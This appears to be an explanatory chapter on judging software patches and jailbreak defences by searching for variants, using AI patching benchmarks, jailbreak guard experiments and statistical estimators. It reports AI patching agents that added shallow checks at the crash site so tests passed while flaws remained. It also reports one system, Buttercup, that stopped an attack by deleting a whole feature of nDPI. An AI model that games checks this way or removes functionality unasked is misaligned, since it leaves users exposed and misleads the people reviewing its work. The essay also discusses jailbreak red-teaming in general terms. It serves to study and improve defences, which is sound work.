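To measure how often this happens, Shen and colleagues gave 213 vulnerabilities to 11 AI patching systems. They chose flaws whose proper repair lay outside the functions named in the crash report, so a check at the crash site was less likely to be enough. They also ran two fuzzers for ten minutes each on every vulnerable program to find more inputs that triggered the flaw. The fuzzer that stayed close to the path of the original crash found a median of 33 new inputs per vulnerability.

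The three best systems stopped the original crash in over 97% of tasks, but withstood all the related inputs in only 76% to 82%. Between 16% and 23% of their apparently successful patches therefore left a variant that a short fuzzing run could find. The argument works well for these patches because the variants shared a cause, they were quick to find, and the researchers' reference repair stopped them all. The comparison can't show how many variants a good repair normally leaves, because Shen and colleagues kept only the crashing inputs that their reference repair stopped.

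Jailbreaks rarely have a known fix against which a developer's defence can be judged. For example, nobody knows how to make a language model resist every version of a role-play attack and still write harmless fiction normally. If the best available defence lets through 30% of the variants, a developer whose model also lets through 30% has done as well as anyone can at present. That 30% shows that the model is vulnerable, but it is poor evidence that the developer was careless.

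A tester can still compare the developer's defence with the best one the developer could reasonably have used. In the Rapid Response experiment, a guard trained on generated examples stopped most unseen variants. If a developer had a seed jailbreak and could have trained such a guard, but blocked only the exact wording, the limits of the field don't explain all the variants that remain.

### What a maintainer's test can show

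A quicker way to judge a patch is to run the tests that the software's maintainers wrote for their own fix. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) did this in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, the Northwestern University study of AI-written patches. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects written in C or C++, Go and Rust, and had three generations of Anthropic's Claude models try to repair them using the same agent software and instructions. To test the patches, they ran each crashing input ten times, then the project's existing tests, and finally the tests the maintainers had added with their fix.

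| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the maintainers' tests | Crash-stopping patches that failed those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The last figure for Opus 4.7 represents 33 of 101 patches. A patch can fail these tests even if it closes the vulnerability, so the figure does not establish that a third of the model's apparent repairs left the vulnerability open.

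One example in the study concerns PHP's `range` function, which makes a list of values between two endpoints. The function crashed when its endpoints were the number 9.9 and an empty array, because PHP treated both as text. The maintainers corrected the condition that decides how to treat the endpoints. A more defensive patch checks just before the unsafe operation and reports an error if either endpoint isn't text. Both patches stop the crash, but the defensive patch fails the maintainers' test because it rejects 9.9 together with the text "0", a pair that PHP is supposed to accept. Nothing in the example suggests that an attacker can still trigger the flaw.

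A test can also be too narrow. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some maintainers' tests may be incomplete or may not reflect everything that makes a patch acceptable. *CWE-bench* (2026), another benchmark for AI agents that repair vulnerabilities, warns that strict checks can reject correct patches that differ from the expected one.

In one case, the evaluation software recorded a correct repair as a failure. Claude Code had fixed a flaw in the Fiber web framework and added its own test to a file that the maintainers had also changed, and the software couldn't combine the two changes. Le and colleagues found that such conflicts could affect about 32% of cases in a full run, so their system now restores the original test files first.

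A patch can also pass its tests while the same flaw survives elsewhere, because maintainers may test only the function in the original report, as WebKit's developers did in 2013. The one-third figure could therefore be higher or lower than the share of patches that leave a variant.

A failed test is still a good reason to look for variants. Shen and colleagues read the 18 patches by one leading agent that failed only because the program's output was wrong, and judged that none had properly fixed the vulnerability. In the mruby case, the wrong output and the remaining crashes both came from the uncorrected limit. An engineer whose patch fails a maintainer's test should therefore read the patch and fuzz the program around the original input before deciding which kind of failure it is.

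### How strongly a few successes count

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the result is under one explanation than under the other. Suppose each variant has a 5% chance of success against a defence aimed at the cause, and a 50% chance against one aimed at the reported instance. A tester tries ten independent variants, and four succeed. For a success rate p, the probability of exactly four successes is proportional to p⁴(1 − p)⁶, so the ratio between the two explanations is:

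(0.5⁴ × 0.5⁶) / (0.05⁴ × 0.95⁶) ≈ 213

The result is about 213 times as likely if the defence covers only the instance as it is if the defence is broader. Each success favours the narrow defence by a factor of ten, while each failure favours the broader one by a factor of 1.9. Two successes in ten would slightly favour the broader defence, but three would favour the narrow one by about 11 to 1.

The ten variants may not be independent, though. Suppose the tester wrote five versions of a story about a museum guide and five of a story about a night guard. Four of the guide versions work, and the other six variants fail. If the five versions of each story nearly always succeed or fail together, the tester has learned little more than that one story works and the other doesn't. The ten attempts then count as about two independent trials with one success, and the ratio falls to (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.05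 × 0.95), or about 5 to 1.

This difference can change the conclusion. Someone who knows that the museum hired good engineers might start by thinking that a broad defence is ten times as likely as a narrow one. After four successes in ten independent trials, they should think the narrow defence is about 21 times as likely. After ten near-copies that count as only two independent trials, they should still think the broad defence is nearly twice as likely.

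The assumed success rates matter just as much. If even the best defence aimed at the cause lets through 20% of the variants, four successes in ten independent trials favour the narrow defence by only about 2.3 to 1. This is often the situation with jailbreaks. The tester should estimate the rates by trying the same variants on defences whose training is known, such as one guard trained only on the seed and another trained on many variants.

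These ratios also assume that the tester reports every attempt. Someone who tries 1,000 variants against the better defence should expect about 50 successes. If they publish only ten attempts, four of them successful, readers will think the defence is much weaker than it is.

The ratio can't show that both explanations are wrong. In Rapid Response, a guard trained on repeats of the observed jailbreaks let through 12% of attacks. If a similar guard let through four of ten independent variants, chance would be a poor explanation, because a guard with a 12% failure rate would let through four or more only about 2% of the time. The tester should then consider whether the guard was switched off, or whether the new attacks were much stronger than those in the experiment.

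### From one bad defence to the process behind it

Bugs cluster, so an area with many bugs may not represent the whole program. Ozment and Schechter counted 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD. Seventeen were in one kernel directory, and many of those involved the handling of signals, which are messages that interrupt a running program. The number of vulnerabilities per million lines of new or changed code ranged from zero in some versions to 33 in another, with an average of 6.6.

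A search for variants starts where somebody has already found a bug, so it is especially likely to start in an area with unusually many flaws. A tester who finds ten variants in OpenBSD's signal handling and assumes that the rest of the system is equally bad will probably greatly overestimate the number of flaws. Flaws may also look more clustered than they are because people search some areas harder than others. Ozment and Schechter point out that the OpenBSD version with the most vulnerabilities per line had introduced new encryption software, which probably attracted more people looking for flaws.

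Evidence about how a defence was made can justify a broader conclusion. If a vendor's engineers repair each reported function but never search for copies of the mistake, a surviving copy is a result of their normal practice, and there is reason to suspect their other patches too. If they always search but one person overlooked a file, the surviving copy is much weaker evidence about the rest of the vendor's work.

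The AI agents in *PatchBench* tended to repeat the same kind of mistake across projects. Of the 81 patches by OpenAI's Codex that stopped the original crash but failed a later check, 41 added an incomplete check near the crash. The other two agents that Shen and colleagues reviewed in this way made the same kind of mistake in slightly over half of such patches. Someone who knows that one of these agents wrote a vendor's patches should therefore look for this mistake in the agent's other patches, even in unrelated software.

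Outsiders who can't see the process can test it by choosing other patches or components at random and searching each with equal effort. Random selection matters because choosing the components with the most known bugs would repeat the original bias. For a chatbot, the tester could choose several kinds of attack and several prohibited subjects without first checking which ones had succeeded elsewhere.

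### Estimating how many variants remain

Two independent searches for variants can be used to estimate how many variants exist, through a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists sometimes use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, then counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch.

Suppose one team finds 20 variants and another finds 15, with five in common. The second team found a quarter of the first team's variants. If it was equally likely to find every variant, its 15 should be a quarter of the total, which gives an estimate of 60. The teams have found 30 different variants between them, so about 30 remain. In general, if two searches find n₁ and n₂ variants with m in common, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m.

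If the teams have 12 variants in common instead of five, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. They have already found 23 of those, leaving about two. The first search found 20 variants in both cases, but the defender has far more work left when the teams have only five in common.

With only five variants in common, the estimate is very uncertain. A standard correction for small samples lowers it from 60 to 55, with a rough 95% range from the 30 already found to about 83. With 12 in common, the top of the range is only about 28.

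However, these ranges assume that the searches are independent. Two teams that use the same CodeQL query will find the same variants and miss any that the query can't detect. Their results may overlap completely, in which case the formula gives an estimate of zero remaining variants, even if the query missed some. Two teams that use the same AI model may have a similar problem.

Even when the searches are independent, the estimate can be too low if some variants are much easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 100 variants, and each search has an 80% chance of finding any of the 20 easy ones and a 5% chance of finding any of the 80 hard ones. On average, each search finds 16 easy variants and four hard ones, and two searches have about 13 finds in common, nearly all easy. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 13, or about 31. The two teams would have found about 27 variants between them,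 so they would think they had nearly finished when they had missed over 70.

*CWE-bench* suggests that AI agents find the same tasks hard. Agents must find and repair vulnerabilities without being told the type of flaw or its location. The best agent solved 198 of 250 tasks, and the three leading agents together solved 226, leaving 24 unsolved. If the three had missed tasks independently, fewer would have remained: about two if the other two agents had each missed about a fifth of the tasks, as the best one did, and about 13 even if they had each missed half. A second or third agent still helps, since the other two solved 28 tasks that the best one missed, but agreement between agents is weak evidence that they have found everything.

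Dividing the work between searches causes the opposite error. If one team examines only the code that reads albums and the other only the code that prints them, the teams will find no variants in common, even if together they find every variant. The formula then divides by zero and gives no finite estimate.

People often discover the same vulnerability independently within a short time, as Ozment showed using Microsoft's patch announcements and public reports. Google reported more such collisions in 2022, both between attackers and between attackers and researchers. Frequent collisions might mean that few exploitable bugs remain, but they would also happen if everyone looked in the same places with similar tools.

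For jailbreaks, testers must first agree on when two attacks are the same. Two teams may have no attacks in common if they compare exact wordings, since an attack can be reworded almost without limit, but nearly all in common if they compare broad families such as "role play". It is probably most useful to compare narrow mechanisms that a developer could try to repair, though the estimate will still depend on how the testers define them.

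### Testing as the discovery of species

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied a wider range of ecological methods to software testing. Each input from a fuzzer is like an animal collected in a survey, and each thing it reveals, such as a distinct bug or a part of the code that no earlier input had reached, is like a species. One input can belong to several species, just as one jailbreak can belong to several families.

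A tester can use the rarest species in the sample to estimate how much remains unseen. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) defines the discovery probability as the chance that the next input will reveal a new species. In its simplest form, the Good-Turing estimate of this probability is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and n is the number of inputs. If 1,000 altered album files reveal 12 bugs, three of them only once, the next file has about a 0.3% chance of revealing a new bug. The method works because the tester nearly missed the bugs that appeared once, so a large number of them suggests that similar bugs remain unfound.

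Ecologists can also estimate the total number of species. A widely used formula by the statistician Anne Chao adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already seen, where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. If three of the 12 bugs appeared once and two appeared twice, the estimate is 12 + 9/4, or about 14. This is usually a minimum, because very rare species may not appear in the sample.

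Rare species are a serious problem in software, and Böhme describes a program as containing a very large number of them. Suppose 1,000 undiscovered bugs each have a one-in-a-billion chance of being triggered by any given input. The next input has only a one-in-a-million chance of revealing a new bug. A low discovery probability is a good reason to stop using that fuzzer in the same way, but it isn't evidence that the program is nearly free of bugs.

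A discovery can also change later samples, because many fuzzers create new inputs by modifying any input that reaches new code. After weeks with few discoveries, one input may reach a new part of the program and quickly lead to many more, which an estimate made the day before would have missed. Jailbreak tools that rewrite their prompts based on the model's replies probably have the same problem.

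The estimates cover only the variants that a particular method can find, which may be far fewer than the program contains. AFL missed a SQLite bug that Big Sleep found, and no calculation from AFL's results alone would have revealed it.

### Whether finding bugs uses them up

If a program contains a limited number of bugs, finding and repairing them should eventually make new ones harder to find. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) looked for this effect in a public vulnerability database. He found no clear decline in the rate of discovery as Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 aged. When he grouped vulnerabilities by the year they first appeared in a program, only one of the four years he studied, 1999, showed a clear decline.

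Rescorla also combined 1,391 vulnerabilities, although he knew that this would exaggerate any decline in the rate of discovery. Even then, people took about two and a half years to find half of them. He concluded that he couldn't rule out a constant rate, in which case the effort spent finding bugs might not be making software noticeably safer.

He used this result to question whether people should publish the bugs they find. Let p be the chance that an attacker will rediscover a bug if its finder stays silent. An attacker who does so causes some harm in secret (C₁), followed by the harm that occurs after the bug becomes public (C₂). Publishing the bug now causes C₂ immediately, because many users are slow to install patches. Publishing therefore reduces the expected harm only if:

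p(C₁ + C₂) > C₂

If a program has very many bugs and people find them in random order, p is close to zero and publishing does more harm than good. Rescorla's calculation assumes that each remaining bug is equally likely to be found next. Variants often break this assumption, because a published patch for `read_title` also points to `read_author`. A vendor that has already published the seed can't rely on a large supply of other bugs to keep the seed's siblings hidden.

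One critic told Rescorla that, in his experience, the bugs he found were often ones that others were likely to find. Rescorla replied on a mailing list in June 2004 that how common independent rediscovery was remained an open question that needed more study. Ozment's evidence from Microsoft products the following year suggested that rediscovery was too common to ignore.

Ozment and Schechter then challenged the other part of Rescorla's argument. They used OpenBSD's code history to determine when each vulnerability had entered the program, which was more reliable than the version numbers in Rescorla's database. They studied 87 vulnerabilities that were present in May 1998. Reports of these fell from 58 in the first half of their seven-and-a-half-year study to 28 in the second half. Only one of seven statistical models fitted the data well. Its estimate was that people had found 67.6% of the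 original vulnerabilities, which implies that about 40 remained.

This is good evidence that discoveries were slowing, but weaker evidence that the bugs were running out. Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how many people were searching or how skilled they were, so some of the decline could reflect less interest in old code. They also had to count some patches containing several secret fixes as one vulnerability, which could make the decline look faster than it was. They chose OpenBSD because its developers worked unusually hard on security, so the result may not apply to the systems Rescorla studied.

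Later research suggests that the answer varies between projects. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on Firefox. They found that both became less vulnerable over time, although newer developers didn't necessarily write safer code. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* reports no significant trend across projects, but strong increases or decreases in some of them.

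Developers can more easily find and fix every variant of a single software mistake than every bug in a program. The search of the album program returned only five places, all of which an engineer could check even if the program contained thousands of unrelated bugs. A high yield can therefore be good for users if the developers fix everything it reveals. Repeating the search after the repairs, preferably with a different method as well, would show whether few variants remain. A chatbot's developer can also repeat a search after repairs, but has no complete list of places to examine.

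### What a low yield shows

A low yield is strong evidence for a defence only if the search would have found variants had they existed. With the earlier success rates of 5% and 50%, no successes in ten independent trials favour the broader defence by about 613 to 1. But if the tester is so inexperienced that only one in ten of the attacks that should work does, the success rates fall to 0.5% and 5%. The same result then favours the broader defence by only 1.6 to 1, which is very weak evidence.

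OpenSSL shows how a weak search can mislead people over a longer period. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* warns that a project may have few known vulnerabilities because it makes little effort to find them. A jailbreak test that repeats one wording may likewise find few bypasses because it searches so narrowly, which is why the 99% figure for Fable 5's repaired classifier is hard to judge.

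Testers can measure how well a search finds variants by hiding known ones in a copy of the software. If the search finds 18 of 20 hidden variants and no others, the program probably has few variants of that kind. If it finds only two of the 20, finding no others is weak evidence that few exist. The hidden variants need to resemble real ones, since a search that finds obvious mistakes may still miss subtle ones. Testers could make realistic examples with the method of Shen and colleagues, who moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same programs and altered the surrounding code so that agents couldn't simply repeat the published repair. For jailbreaks, a tester could use a model with a known weakness and check whether the search finds attacks that exploit it.

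Even a strong search can miss an incomplete fix. Shen and colleagues tested Codex's patches with related crashing inputs, harmless inputs and each project's own tests, then read the patches that passed every test. They judged that 7.1% still left part of the root cause in place.

A defence can also produce a low yield by disabling what it was meant to protect. In one *PatchBench* task, an AI system called Buttercup had to repair a memory overflow in nDPI, a program that identifies types of network traffic. It stopped the original attack by deleting the whole section of code that extracted information about encrypted connections, so nDPI lost that feature. A museum chatbot would likewise resist variants if it refused every question.
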